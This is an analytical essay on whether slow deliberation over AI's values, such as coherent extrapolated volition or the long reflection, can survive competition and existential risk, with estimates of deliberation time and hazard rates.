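# Competition and security threats as an objection to slow deliberation over AI's values

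## The two routes to AI values and the objection from competition

Developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) must give their systems a goal. This is easy to state for a system that cleans rooms or plays a game, but nobody has proposed a goal that most people accept for a system powerful enough to run an economy or determine humanity's future over the coming centuries. People's values differ, and many people are unsure of their own. Some writers have therefore proposed a way of finding out what goal such a system should have, instead of fixing the answer beforehand.

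The proposals for setting an AI's values take two routes. In one-step extrapolation, an AI computes what people would want if they knew more and thought longer, and then acts on the answer. In ongoing human reflection, living people keep deliberating with an AI's help, and the AI defers to the results. Both routes face the objection that rivals will not wait for a slow process to finish, and that a catastrophe may end it early.

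The case for a procedure rests largely on the history of moral error. Immanuel Kant argued for international cooperation, yet he also ranked the races by moral worth and thought women had no place in civil society. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism, uses this example in an interview (Wiblin and Harris 2018, *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters*). He infers that people today very probably make comparable errors without noticing. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to any plan that builds a short list of moral principles into a machine. He argues that human psychology contains hundreds of drives, so an AI that received ten of them would override the rest, for instance by keeping people from harm at the cost of their liberty. Such plans also leave no way out if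 the programmers chose the wrong ten.

A poll of what people want now would not settle the matter either. In another interview from 2018, the Future of Life Institute's *Moral uncertainty and the path to AI alignment with William MacAskill*, MacAskill separates three problems. The first, the control problem, is getting a system to do what its user intends, such as tidying a room without putting the cat in the bin. The second, which is harder, is adding up the preferences of a whole society. The third, which he calls the actual alignment problem, is working out what is actually right. A society's preferences do not answer that question. MacAskill points out that a few hundred years ago, "what do we want?" would have meant what white men wanted.

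### One-step extrapolation

Yudkowsky wrote the best-known version for the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He called it coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) and applied it to humanity as a whole. The term "volition" distinguishes what a person wants from what that person decides. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is A, but his volition is B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was. An AI that extrapolates volition would start from a detailed model of Fred's mind, add facts he lacks, and compute what the better-informed Fred would choose.

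CEV would do this for everyone, under a definition with several clauses:

- *Knew more.* The AI corrects mistakes of fact, as with the boxes.
- *Thought faster.* The AI works out what people would prefer after another week on the problem, or with better reasoning.
- *Were more the people we wished we were.* People have traits they would remove if they could. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. The AI leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.
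- *Had grown up farther together.* The AI models people as they influence one another, because nobody forms values alone in a padded cell.
- *Converges and coheres.* The AI acts where the extrapolated wishes agree. Where humanity's course hangs on decisions that people have yet to make, it leaves the options open.
- *Extrapolated and interpreted as we wish.* People's own reflective wishes determine which of their desires count, and the procedure may rewrite or replace itself.

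Agreement here depends on how strong and settled people's preferences are, not only on how many people hold them. A strong, settled preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%. Yudkowsky also wanted to require more agreement for steering people towards a particular future than for warning them away from one, although he treated these rules as provisional. If humanity's wishes turn out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, a young AI of this kind should leave the question pending and call a programmer, or shut down in an orderly way, rather than guess.

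Yudkowsky describes CEV as an "initial dynamic", meaning a starting procedure for working out what solution people want. The answer might be a constitution, a legislature, a different AI or no AI at all. The "one step" therefore goes from people as they are to a computed judgement about what they would want, with no public deliberation in between.

MacAskill told the Future of Life Institute that CEV had always seemed under-defined to him, though he said he did not know it well. Real preferences are incomplete and often contradictory, so the main difficulty is defining what it means to idealise them. He was harsher about a related but cruder idea, in which people tell very capable AI systems to figure out what is right and then do it. He called this reckless because it closes off options.

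### Ongoing human reflection

The long reflection is the best-known proposal on this route. MacAskill described it to Wiblin and Harris as a state humanity should try to reach, in which the risk of extinction is close to zero and intelligence and technology far exceed today's, but nobody has yet moved to the stars or built civilisation to a single plan. Perhaps ten billion people would then debate what is of value. He offered it as a common goal for people with different values. In *William MacAskill*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he called it an indirect utopia because it postpones the question of what the final utopia should look like.

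AI systems would do moral philosophy, put arguments to people and perhaps create new kinds of experience that bear on moral questions, but people would make the judgements. MacAskill also allows for a gradual transfer of decisions to AI over a very long period. The plan does not require everyone to agree in the end. If some questions stay open, different parts of civilisation could pursue different values.

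Toby Ord, MacAskill's colleague at Oxford, arranged the proposal into a sequence of stages in his book *The Precipice* (2020) and described them again in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). Humanity should first reach what he calls existential security, a lasting protection against existential catastrophe (human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential). It should then undertake the long reflection for as long as necessary, and only afterwards carry out what it has decided. Ord compares the sequence to a household that puts out a fire and fits sprinklers before planning how to use the house. His account makes safety a precondition of reflection, and whether anyone can achieve that safety is a separate question.

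Ord told Andy Fitch of the *Los Angeles Review of Books* that he pictures the reflection as a public conversation that people could join if they wished, while others got on with different projects. In passages of the book quoted in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), he compares it to the Renaissance, an intellectual effort that spanned centuries while ordinary life went on. Humanity could act before finishing the whole inquiry, but it would need enough confidence in the broad shape of its aims before each bold and possibly irreversible step.

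Supporters of slow deliberation differ enormously on how long it should last. The *Long reflection* entry on the Effective Altruism Forum collects most of the published figures. *For A Deep Reflection*, a blog essay, describes a much shorter wait. It imagines a further decade or more of AI progress and argues for postponing the largest decisions until better decision-makers exist.

| Proposed length | Who proposed it | What the time is for |
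|---|---|---|
| A decade or more | *For A Deep Reflection* | Waiting for AI that decides better than people do |
| Centuries, or more | Ord (2020), as quoted by MichaelA | Reflection before major irreversible changes; longer for projects such as settling other galaxies |
| 10,000 years, or tens of thousands | MacAskill (2018), to Wiblin and Harris | Debate among perhaps ten billion people |
| Perhaps tens of thousands of years | Greaves and colleagues (2019), in the research agenda of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, as quoted by MichaelA | Working out what is of value before a decision such as spreading to the stars |
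| Thousands or millions of years | Wei Dai (2019), as quoted by the EA Forum | Working out what is of value |
| Perhaps a million years | MacAskill (2018), to the Future of Life Institute | Thinking about where society should be heading, with options open |

These are mostly judgements about how much time would be worth spending, not forecasts of how long the work would take. They rest on comparing the wait with a future that could run to billions of years. Ord adds that, as the universe expands, about one part in five billion of what humanity could reach becomes unreachable each year. At that rate, a reflection of 10,000 years would forfeit two millionths of the total, and one of a million years 0.02%. This calculation covers only receding galaxies, not losses from disasters or rivals. The economist Robin Hanson (2021), in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, rejects the whole proposal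 as "spectacularly bad", for reasons that concern coordination.

### Lock-in and decisive lead

Lock-in is a state in which nobody can displace a particular set of values or rulers any longer. Ord bases his account of catastrophe on a broader use of this idea, writing in *The Precipice* that losing humanity's potential "means getting locked into a bad set of futures". Those futures might contain no humans, humans who can never rebuild a civilisation, or a working civilisation stuck in a terrible form. He described an example of the last kind to Wiblin and colleagues, in which a few people live well and oppress everyone else, and surveillance, lie detection or genetic engineering keeps the arrangement in place.

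Ord holds that the catastrophe occurs at the moment of lock-in, however long the bad state then lasts. He sees a different sort of failure in a civilisation that drifts down a poor path for millions of years but could turn back at any time. This distinction matters for a slow process of reflection, which can go badly for a century and still recover unless a lock-in interrupts it.

Some lock-in may be unavoidable, even desirable. Ord suggests minimising it overall, but a firm commitment to avoid existential catastrophe is itself a small amount of lock-in. In notes that MichaelA reproduces, he proposes making such commitments very hard to overturn but not permanent, like those in a constitution.

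A decisive lead is an advantage so large that its holder can impose its will and others can no longer respond. One way AI might produce such a lead, according to MacAskill, is a sudden leap to artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with abilities as broad as a person's. This could give very few people enormous power, and the long-run future might then depend on what they happened to prefer. He told the Future of Life Institute that he thought such a leap relatively unlikely, and he saw somewhat more hope if the technology developed over many decades.

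A decisive lead is a position of power, while lock-in is an outcome. The holder of a decisive lead could use it to fix its own values permanently or to preserve others' chance to deliberate. Lock-in can also happen without a leader, as it would if a pandemic killed everyone.

### The objection in premises

Supporters of the long reflection recognized early that competition could prevent it. When asked how likely the plan was, given how nations and economies behave, MacAskill said it was "very unlikely" to happen that way, though he thought careful work could improve the odds. Wiblin and colleagues asked Ord whether market competition or intractable disagreement might stop humanity from reflecting at all, and he said that both worried him. A reader of the collection by MichaelA asked how anyone, short of a totalitarian world government, could stop somebody from acting alone in ways that shape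 the long-term future.

Set out in full, the objection runs as follows:

1. Finding out what AI should serve takes time.
2. During that time, rivals can act without waiting for the result, or disaster can strike.
3. An actor that waits loses influence to those rivals, or loses its life.
4. Preventing these losses takes coordination, which the process does not itself supply.
5. Therefore the process fails before it finishes, or nobody begins it.

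The conclusion has two halves because the losses can break up a process already under way, and the prospect of them can keep anyone from agreeing to wait in the first place.

The objection also applies to the two routes at different times. Ongoing human reflection is vulnerable during the deliberation itself, while much of the danger to CEV comes earlier, when the AI is still being built. One of Yudkowsky's conditions for success is that his project launch its AI before anyone else builds one that can improve itself but do nothing more.

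Each premise can be checked separately. Premise 1 depends on how long each route takes, which is the next subject. Premise 2 depends partly on the yearly risk of catastrophe. The conduct of AI companies and governments shows whether rivals press ahead, and the history of wars and emergencies shows how a crisis affects deliberation that survives it.

Premise 3 needs the most examination. It would fail if AI systems could gather resources for people while those people were still deliberating, so both that possibility and the cases where it wouldn't work need examining. The premise would also be weaker if parties could strike bargains before settling their values, or if latecomers could still claim a share of space, the seabed and computing power. The record of companies that fell behind because they were cautious is also relevant.

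Premise 4 depends on whether a slow process can get the coordination it needs. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* argues that this could be difficult, because removing the risk of nuclear war might require something like a world government, and whether to create one is the kind of choice people were supposed to weigh during the reflection. The conclusion, premise 5, can be judged only after all of these checks, because a process that fails one version of the test may pass another.

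## How long each route takes

Premise 1 of the objection holds that finding out what AI should serve takes time, and how much time depends on the route. In one-step extrapolation, the computation might be quick, but somebody must first build an AI fit to run it, give that AI a model of how people reflect, and find a way to check the output. Ongoing human reflection requires less to be built in advance. How long it takes depends on how fast people can read, argue and change their minds, and on how much of the other work AI can take over.

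### The computation

Paul Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, wrote out one-step extrapolation as an exact mathematical goal. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's phrase for giving an AI a procedure for finding its goal instead of the goal itself. Christiano's procedure has three steps:

1. A mathematical search finds the model of a human mind that explains a set of brain scans.
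2. The definition places this modelled person in an imaginary setting with unlimited computing power. The person can make the setting pleasant, add other people or copies of themselves as colleagues, and study for as long as they like.
3. At the end the setting produces a number, and the goal of the real AI is to make that number as high as possible.

The imagined years of thought don't pass in real time. A reader commenting on *Formalizing value extrapolation*, Christiano's LessWrong post announcing the proposal, pointed out that the AI never has to run the process and only has to reason about what it would probably produce. People can already tell, without simulating a century of thought, that the modelled person would disapprove of torture. Christiano argued that an AI able to reason as well as people do could tell this too. If he is right, the AI can give a rough answer almost at once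 and improve it by thinking longer.

Several readers doubted this. One agreed that in principle the AI need not run the process, but thought it might have to in practice, and might use up a vast share of the universe's resources doing so. Another noted that an AI that starts with no understanding of human values would have nothing to guide it until the result arrived, and could do great damage in the meantime.

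A more technical objection concerned the brain scans. If the definition contained only a cryptographic hash of the scans, a short code from which nobody can in practice recover them, the goal would be mathematically the same, because a long enough search would still find the scans. But the AI could no longer work out from the definition that torture is bad. The shortcut therefore depends on what else the AI knows about people. Christiano hoped the AI would realise that it could watch people or ask them, so somebody has to supply a good model of human reflection before the fast computation is useful.

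Relying on imagined people also raises problems. One reader compared the modelled person to a kidnap victim who must spend a lifetime on a single moral question, and who after ten years might answer wrongly out of spite. Christiano replied that the person would have unlimited computing power and would start by creating a comfortable life. The same reader raised the opposite worry, that someone with every pleasure available would put the work off for ever. Another reader doubted that one person could build a society of colleagues while keeping everyone's values, including their own, from drifting. Anyone planning a real reflection faces similar problems, but the designers of a modelled one must solve them in advance because they cannot step in later. Christiano did not think the proposal was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

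### The work before the computation

Yudkowsky's later position suggests that the preparation would take even longer. According to *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a page on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, CEV is a goal for people who are extremely confident that they can give an AI complicated goals. They might try it with their second advanced AI, but should not try it with their first. The first should be a "Task AGI", which carries out limited jobs for its operators, and its job should be some relatively simple act that removes the immediate danger.

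According to the page, CEV is harder to make safe than a limited task because it is an open-ended mission with no human in charge. Programmers probably could not define its terms formally, since terms such as "know more" themselves depend on value judgments. They might first need to build a system that learns goals, then build on it an AI that understands what its users know they mean, and then tell that AI to carry out CEV. The page concludes that getting all of this right on the first attempt seems improbable unless CEV turns out to be simpler than it looks and there is an unusually long time to prepare.

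Arbital's advice is to aim for the Task AGI if general AI is 20 years away or less, which it probably is. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) think AI will likely match all human research effort within two decades, and quite possibly well within one. In a 2023 note on the Arbital page, Yudkowsky wrote that CEV probably wasn't a good move for people of ordinary human intelligence to attempt, even with a long time to deliberate.

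An estimate for one-step extrapolation should therefore include at least the time needed to build a first AI that people can trust, use it to make the world safe enough to continue, build the second AI, and check the answer. The computation adds to this total but may be the shortest part. If it takes five to ten years after AI matches human researchers to develop systems trustworthy enough for such a question, the route takes that long even if the computation takes only a few hours.

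### Checking the answer

A project could save time by letting its AI act without first checking the result. Arbital illustrates the temptation and the danger with a story about ancient Greeks who build a superintelligence. If they gave it their own values, it would fill the future with glorious deaths in battle. If they instead build it to follow coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) and check the result first, they may be horrified to find no glorious deaths and override it, which defeats the purpose of using CEV. If they don't check and their program contains a mistake, it may turn their world into paperclips.

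The page suggests a compromise in which a single person sees the output and says only "proceed" or "stop". After a "stop", the programmers learn nothing else. This is quick, but it relies heavily on one reader's judgment, and some correct answers may be unreadable. In 2004, Yudkowsky described a measure of this called distance. A short-distance answer is one that people would readily accept once it was explained. A medium-distance answer would seem obvious to them only after long education and argument. A long-distance answer is one that people as they are now could not understand.

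He illustrated the gap with Fred, whom he now imagined as a hunter-gatherer from islands where nobody has heard of AI. Even with a successful crash course, Fred would need years before he could write the code of a good AI. Anyone who has to judge a medium-distance answer would also need time to learn. They can either trust the AI or insist on understanding the result before it acts. If they insist, the time it takes to educate them is added back to the schedule, and one-step extrapolation becomes a form of ongoing reflection with the conclusion supplied at the start.

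Supporters of slow deliberation can therefore reply that a fast answer nobody can check saves no time if it is wrong. Acting on it may be irreversible, and if someone does catch the mistake, the work has to start again. Arbital also warns against taking a dozen tries at defining coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), because the version that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

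Such flaws can stay hidden for a long time. In a 2023 note, nineteen years after publishing CEV, Yudkowsky credited Thomas Cederborg with finding a serious flaw in one of Bostrom's bargaining schemes. The page had used that scheme to explain how CEV might weigh minorities. In the scheme, bargaining starts from the prospect that a randomly chosen party becomes dictator. If 1% of people sincerely wanted to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell were 100 times as bad as a good future is good, they could demand the entire future in exchange for restraint. Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason to abandon that starting point.

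The reply shows that skipping the check is reckless, but it does not slow other developers down. A project that cannot verify its AI's moral reasoning cannot safely act on the AI's conclusions or build a stronger system, so it stalls while less careful developers continue.

### How long groups of people take

There are real cases of ongoing human reflection to measure. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, 99 citizens chaired by a judge, spent five weekends on abortion between November 2016 and April 2017. A parliamentary committee then studied its recommendations, the government drafted a constitutional amendment, and voters approved it in May 2018. The process took eighteen months from the first weekend to the vote. It dealt with a single question in one country, about a constitutional provision that the Irish had argued over since 1983.

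AI companies have consulted the public much faster, on narrower questions. In 2023 Anthropic, the maker of Claude, worked with the Collective Intelligence Project to ask about 1,000 Americans what principles a chatbot should follow. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, an average of fewer than 40 per person. Anthropic then trained a model on the result. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published a similar exercise in 2025. It asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge possible chatbot answers, compared their views with its rules for model behaviour, and changed some of the rules.

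Both exercises show that a company can collect opinions from a thousand people and act on them. They provide little evidence about how long deliberation takes, because participants mostly voted or gave ratings and did not have to respond to one another. Polis, the online tool that Anthropic used, groups people by how they vote, which shows where they disagree but does not resolve the disagreement.

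Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine" comes closer to real deliberation. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes how an AI was trained to mediate between people who disagreed on social and political issues. Each participant wrote an opinion. The AI drafted statements that the group might share, then revised them after participants criticised them. The study involved 5,734 people, and *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that the work took place in April and May 2023 with participants from the UK.

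People preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. The margin was modest. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56% preferred the AI's statements. It matters more for estimating speed that participants often changed their views, and that Tessler and colleagues found groups less divided after AI mediation but not after simply sharing opinions. A machine can therefore do a mediator's work for many groups at once.

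The groups reached a limited kind of agreement. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a follow-up essay about the same system, explains "common ground" as the propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing them deeply. That may be enough to settle a local policy, but it falls well short of a considered judgement about what AI should serve for centuries. The essay also describes a more modest output, a record of what the group does and doesn't agree on, which sets the agenda for its next discussion. A long reflection would need a great many such rounds.

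There is also a dispute about whether reaching agreement faster means deliberating faster. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises a 2025 critique by Volpe, who argues that training a system to produce consensus may conflict with deliberation as Habermas understood it. If so, an AI mediator could shorten the process by leaving out part of the deliberation.

### Predicting what people would conclude

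If AI could predict people's considered judgements, much of the talking would be unnecessary. The Habermas Machine already uses a small version of this idea. One language model writes candidate statements and a second predicts how strongly each participant will endorse them, so the system can discard weak drafts before anyone reads them. But it predicts reactions only a few minutes ahead, and participants then correct those predictions with their criticisms.

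A Stanford-led team tested prediction over a wider range in 2024. Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered survey questions as that person. On the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on American attitudes, the models matched the participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants themselves did when they retook it two weeks later.

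This is impressive, but it measures something different from what either route needs. Survey answers record what people think now, while CEV depends on what they would think after learning far more. Testing a prediction of that would mean recording it first, letting the person deliberate, and then comparing the prediction with what they concluded. Participants in the Habermas Machine study often changed their minds in discussion, so even a perfect model of their opinions beforehand would have been wrong about many of their opinions afterwards. For a deliberation lasting decades, there is no finished case to compare a prediction with.

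### How much AI could shorten deliberation

AI mediators barely reduce the time participants must spend, so human attention still limits how fast deliberation can go. *Habermolt* (2026) observes that these mediators can combine hundreds or thousands of opinions far more efficiently than a human facilitator could, but participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion moves on.

A formula that computer engineers know as Amdahl's law makes the effect precise. Let *f* be the share of the process that must run at human pace, and *a* the factor by which AI speeds up the rest. Then

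speed-up = 1/(*f* + (1 − *f*)/*a*)

A deliberation might take 50 years without AI. If a fifth of it must run at human pace and AI does the rest 1,000 times faster, the speed-up is 1/(0.2 + 0.8/1,000), or about 5, and the process takes about 10 years. If only a twentieth must run at human pace, the speed-up is about 20 and the process takes about 2.5 years.

| Share at human pace (*f*) | Length if AI does the rest 10x faster | Length if AI does the rest 1,000x faster |
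|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27.5 years | 25 years |
| 20% | 14 years | 10 years |
| 5% | 7.3 years | 2.5 years |
| 1% | 5.5 years | 7 months |

Faster AI soon stops shortening the process. With *f* at 20%, even an infinitely fast AI could not reduce the 50 years to less than 10. Getting below 10 years would require a smaller human share.

Under the same formula, MacAskill's figure of 10,000 years would shrink to about 510 years with *f* at 5%, and to 110 years at 1%. A long reflection might last only weeks if vast numbers of fast AI systems did most of the thinking, but people would have to finish their own part in that time too. For 10,000 years of work to fit into four weeks, people's share would have to be less than a thousandth of 1%.

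Nobody has measured *f* for a question this large, and the Irish case shows how hard that would be. The assembly met on abortion for roughly ten days in eighteen months, or about 2% of the time. AI could not have replaced all of the other 98%, because members were thinking about the question between weekends, politicians were taking positions, and millions of voters were making up their minds. AI could have drafted the briefing papers and the bill in hours, but it could not have hurried the public without doing some of the persuading, which has its own dangers.

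A society can also choose a smaller *f*. *Habermolt* examines one way to do this, using AI representatives to deliberate on people's behalf. This saves the participants' time, but the result is only as good as the representatives' predictions of what those people would have concluded. The more deliberation a society delegates in this way, the closer it comes to one-step extrapolation, and the more it needs the kind of check described above.

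### The pace of everything else

Whether 10 years is long depends on what happens in the meantime. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI able to do researchers' work would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in under a decade. They estimate that human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while AI research effort is growing at least 25-fold a year as models become more efficient and more chips are available to run them. Once AI effort matches human effort, the total will grow at close to the AI rate.

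Progress would grow more slowly than research effort, because discoveries get harder to find and researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. Allowing for both effects, they calculate that a century of progress in ten years requires research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade, and they conservatively project a ten-million-fold increase. Slow experiments and equipment shortages would hold progress back, but they think the projected increase exceeds the required one by enough to compensate. They argue partly that rapid advances in mathematics, computing and simulation could bring the average across fields to a century's progress even if medicine did not advance. This gives weaker support to the objection from competition, since a rival becomes dangerous through weapons, factories and chips rather than through theorems. However, they also expect robots to speed up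 industry, though with a slower start.

MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the past century's technology arriving ten times as fast. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the talks, believed that even a 24-hour deadline would have led to a different and much riskier decision. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI advisers to help, but they think the speed of human brains and institutional timetables will still limit good decisions.

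If technology moves ten times faster than it does today, as they estimate, deliberation must also speed up tenfold to keep pace. With AI 1,000 times faster at its part, this requires a human share of just under 10%. At 5%, deliberation would outpace technology. At 20%, it would fall behind, because the 50-year process would take 10 years, and those 10 years would contain a century of technological change, twice what 50 years would contain at today's pace.

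Measured progress in AI is already fast compared with any of these timetables. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote, the length of task that leading models could complete, measured by how long a human expert would take, was doubling about every seven months. More recent estimates are shorter. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). The UK AI Security Institute, using a stricter standard of success, put it at 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). If task length doubled every four months, AI systems would go from one-hour tasks to tasks of about 23 hours during a process as long as Ireland's, and about 180 hours during the 2.5-year deliberation. These are extrapolations, and METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Still, by the time a group finished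 deliberating, AI systems would be very different from those it had started with.

How much the length of deliberation matters depends on who else is building AI systems. If the first successful project gains a decisive lead, it can deliberate for as long as it likes, because nobody can force it to decide sooner. If many AI systems compete, deliberation has to produce an early answer, or a series of answers that improve over time, because each party needs to know which resources are worth acquiring. A process that gives one verdict after 50 years would be useless under such competition, however good the verdict.

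The available time may also change. A project might have months while rivals are close behind and centuries once it is secure, or it might start with a comfortable lead and lose it. It is therefore more useful to estimate how good a process's answer would be after a month, a year and a decade than to estimate a single finishing date. Christiano's version of CEV does well on this measure if its early guesses are sound, and very badly if the AI acts on poor ones. A citizens' assembly can give a provisional answer within months and revise it later, as long as nobody has made the first answer permanent.

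## What each year of waiting risks

A ten-year deliberation and a 10,000-year one can face the same danger each year and still have very different chances of finishing. The usual measure of that danger is the hazard rate, the probability per year that a catastrophe ends the process, given that it has not yet happened. If the hazard rate *h* stays constant, the chance of surviving *T* years is

S(T) = e^(−hT)

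Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in six, which is about 0.18% a year. As Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, calculate, a risk that stayed at this level would bring the chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years to 84%. That leaves a 16% chance of survival. The same formula gives the chances for other lengths and levels of risk:

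| Risk per century | Survives 10 years | 50 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in six | 98% | 91% | 16% | About 1 in 80 million |
| 1% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 99.99% | 99.95% | 99% | 90% |

MacAskill's 10,000 years would have a 90% chance of being completed only if the risk were about 0.1% per century, roughly 160 times lower than Ord's estimate. For a million years, the risk would have to be about 0.001% per century. Ord puts the risk from natural causes alone, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at 0.01% per century, so even if humanity removed every danger of its own making, it would have only a 37% chance of lasting the million years.

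Short deliberations are much less risky. At Ord's level of risk, a ten-year process has a 2% chance of ending in catastrophe. But the years in which companies and states are building very powerful AI may be far more dangerous than an average year of the century. At a hazard rate of 5% a year, the chance of surviving ten years is 61%, and the chance of surviving fifty is 8%.

Ord's one in six is a considered judgement, since nobody can measure the frequency of an event that has never happened. Other estimates are as high or higher, though they are for different outcomes. The astronomer Martin Rees put the chance of civilisation collapsing by 2100 at 50%, and the median guess at a 2008 Oxford conference was a 19% chance of human extinction by then.

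### State risk and transition risk

Multiplying a yearly risk by the length of the wait works only for some dangers. In his book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom distinguishes state risks from transition risks, which he calls step risks. A state risk comes from remaining in a vulnerable condition, such as a world with thousands of nuclear weapons on alert, and it grows with every year spent there. A transition risk comes from a move from one condition to another, such as switching on the first superintelligent AI. Waiting does not add to a transition risk, and may reduce it if people use the time to prepare.

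Ord's estimate mixes the two kinds of risk. He attributes much of the danger to AI whose goals conflict with people's, and a large part of that is transition risk. Applying his one-in-six estimate to each of ten centuries counts the AI transition ten times, even if nobody switches on such a system during the reflection. The 16% chance of survival in the table is therefore too low for a world that holds off on building one.

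Competition can turn the same danger back into a state risk. If a dozen rivals can each build the system and none has agreed to wait, every year carries some chance that one of them will go ahead. The hazard rate of a slow process therefore depends on whether rivals have stopped, as well as on how many weapons and pathogens exist.

### Safety before reflection

Ord places safety ahead of the long reflection because of these numbers. In a passage that opens *For A Deep Reflection*, he writes that once humanity achieves existential security, "we will have room to breathe". According to *What is existential security*, a commentary on Ord's book, he treats the total risk over humanity's future as a fixed budget that each generation should use sparingly.

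Humanity cannot survive indefinitely under a constant risk of existential catastrophe, even a low one. At 1% per century, it would last another 100 centuries on average. If the risk started at 1% and fell by a tenth each century, the chance of never suffering such a catastrophe would be just over 90%. If it started at one in six and fell at the same rate, that chance would be only about 17%.

Ord thinks a steady decline in risk may be easier to achieve than it sounds. An institution that manages risk well can go on doing so in later centuries without fresh effort, and new man-made dangers may stop appearing if technology reaches a ceiling. Building such safeguards might require settling questions that the reflection was supposed to leave open, which is a coordination problem discussed later in this report.

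### Whether the risk will fall

The time of perils hypothesis, named after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan's, is the idea that risk is high now and will drop for good if humanity survives the next few centuries. The philosopher David Thorstad finds it poorly supported in *High risk, low reward* (2023). People think the risk is high because technology has given humanity new means of destroying itself. Future technology will be more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests the risk will rise unless something intervenes.

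Thorstad examines several developments that might sharply reduce existential risk. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad finds that neither says much about how this would happen or why it would cut the risk so sharply. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids but do little against a hostile superintelligence or an engineered pandemic, which could also spread to Mars. International unity would help somewhat, because a world authority would care about everyone's survival, while a national government cares mainly about its own citizens'. But several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so unity would make survival at most 20 times as important to their governments, an increase Thorstad considers far too small.

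The length of the dangerous period matters as much as what ends it. At a risk of 20% per century, the figure Thorstad uses for illustration, humanity has a 64% chance of getting through two dangerous centuries, a 33% chance of getting through five, and about a 1% chance of getting through twenty.

Jebari and Adler, writing for the Institute for Futures Studies in Sweden, think Thorstad has misunderstood how unity would help. They think the danger comes more from the structure of world politics than from how much each government cares. Great powers that fear one another build dangerous weapons in a hurry. The Soviet Union could produce up to 90 tons of weaponised smallpox, and its biological weapons programme accidentally released anthrax in 1979. A "world system of governance", which could range from a world state to a dense union of countries, would, they argue, make wars and arms races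 less likely and make it easier to cooperate against pandemics.

Jebari and Adler argue that such a system will probably emerge, because several theories of international relations predict it. Alexander Wendt, for example, thinks that states and individuals will keep struggling for recognition until a world state guarantees it, and he guesses that this will take about 200 years. Jebari and Adler also cite the growth of trade from about 25% of world output in 1972 to about 63% in 2022. John Mearsheimer, a leading realist, rejects the prediction because he thinks that states without an authority above them must compete for power, and that international institutions serve only the interests of the strongest states.

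Jebari and Adler make a good case that a world system would reduce risk, but a much weaker one that it will arrive in time. If humanity's risk of not surviving is one in six per century, it has a 69% chance of lasting through Wendt's 200-year timeline, and most forecasts place very capable AI well within that period. Growth in trade is also weak evidence that a political union will form.

Still, Thorstad disputes the claim that reducing existential risk today has astronomical value, which requires risk to stay very low for a very long time. A long reflection could tolerate a higher risk over a shorter period. If the risk fell to 1% per century, about a seventeenth of Ord's figure, a 1,000-year reflection would have a 90% chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe. Jebari and Adler claim only that humanity would probably survive the centuries, and perhaps the millennia, after the dangerous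 period. If they are right, that would be enough for the shorter versions of the long reflection.

In a footnote, Thorstad also sets aside the argument that matters most here, which is that AI might itself end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage the risks. Yudkowsky's plan for a limited first AI that removes the immediate danger is a version of this idea. It could shorten the wait for safety from centuries to years, but somebody would first have to get through the riskiest transition.

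The present risk may also be lower than Ord thinks. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, cites the economist Nicholas Stern, who used an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, and another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, who thought this at least ten times too high. Over 1,000 years, Stern's figure gives a 37% chance of survival, and a tenth of it gives 90%. Someone unsure which is right should average the two chances of survival, which gives 64%, rather than the two annual risks, which gives 58%. Over long periods, most of the overall chance of survival comes from the possibility that the annual risk is lower than it appears.

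### The physical cost of delay

Even if nothing goes wrong, unused resources are lost during each year of waiting, because the universe is expanding and stars are burning out. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom suggested that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains the Milky Way, could hold 10^23 people. If so, each year of delay in settling it would lose up to 10^23 years of human life.

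Bostrom concluded that even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes an existential catastrophe less likely, because a delay loses only a small fraction of the total value, while a catastrophe loses all of it. In *The precipice*, Ord puts the loss from each year of delay at one part in five billion. Christiano has guessed that it is one part in a billion, five times as much.

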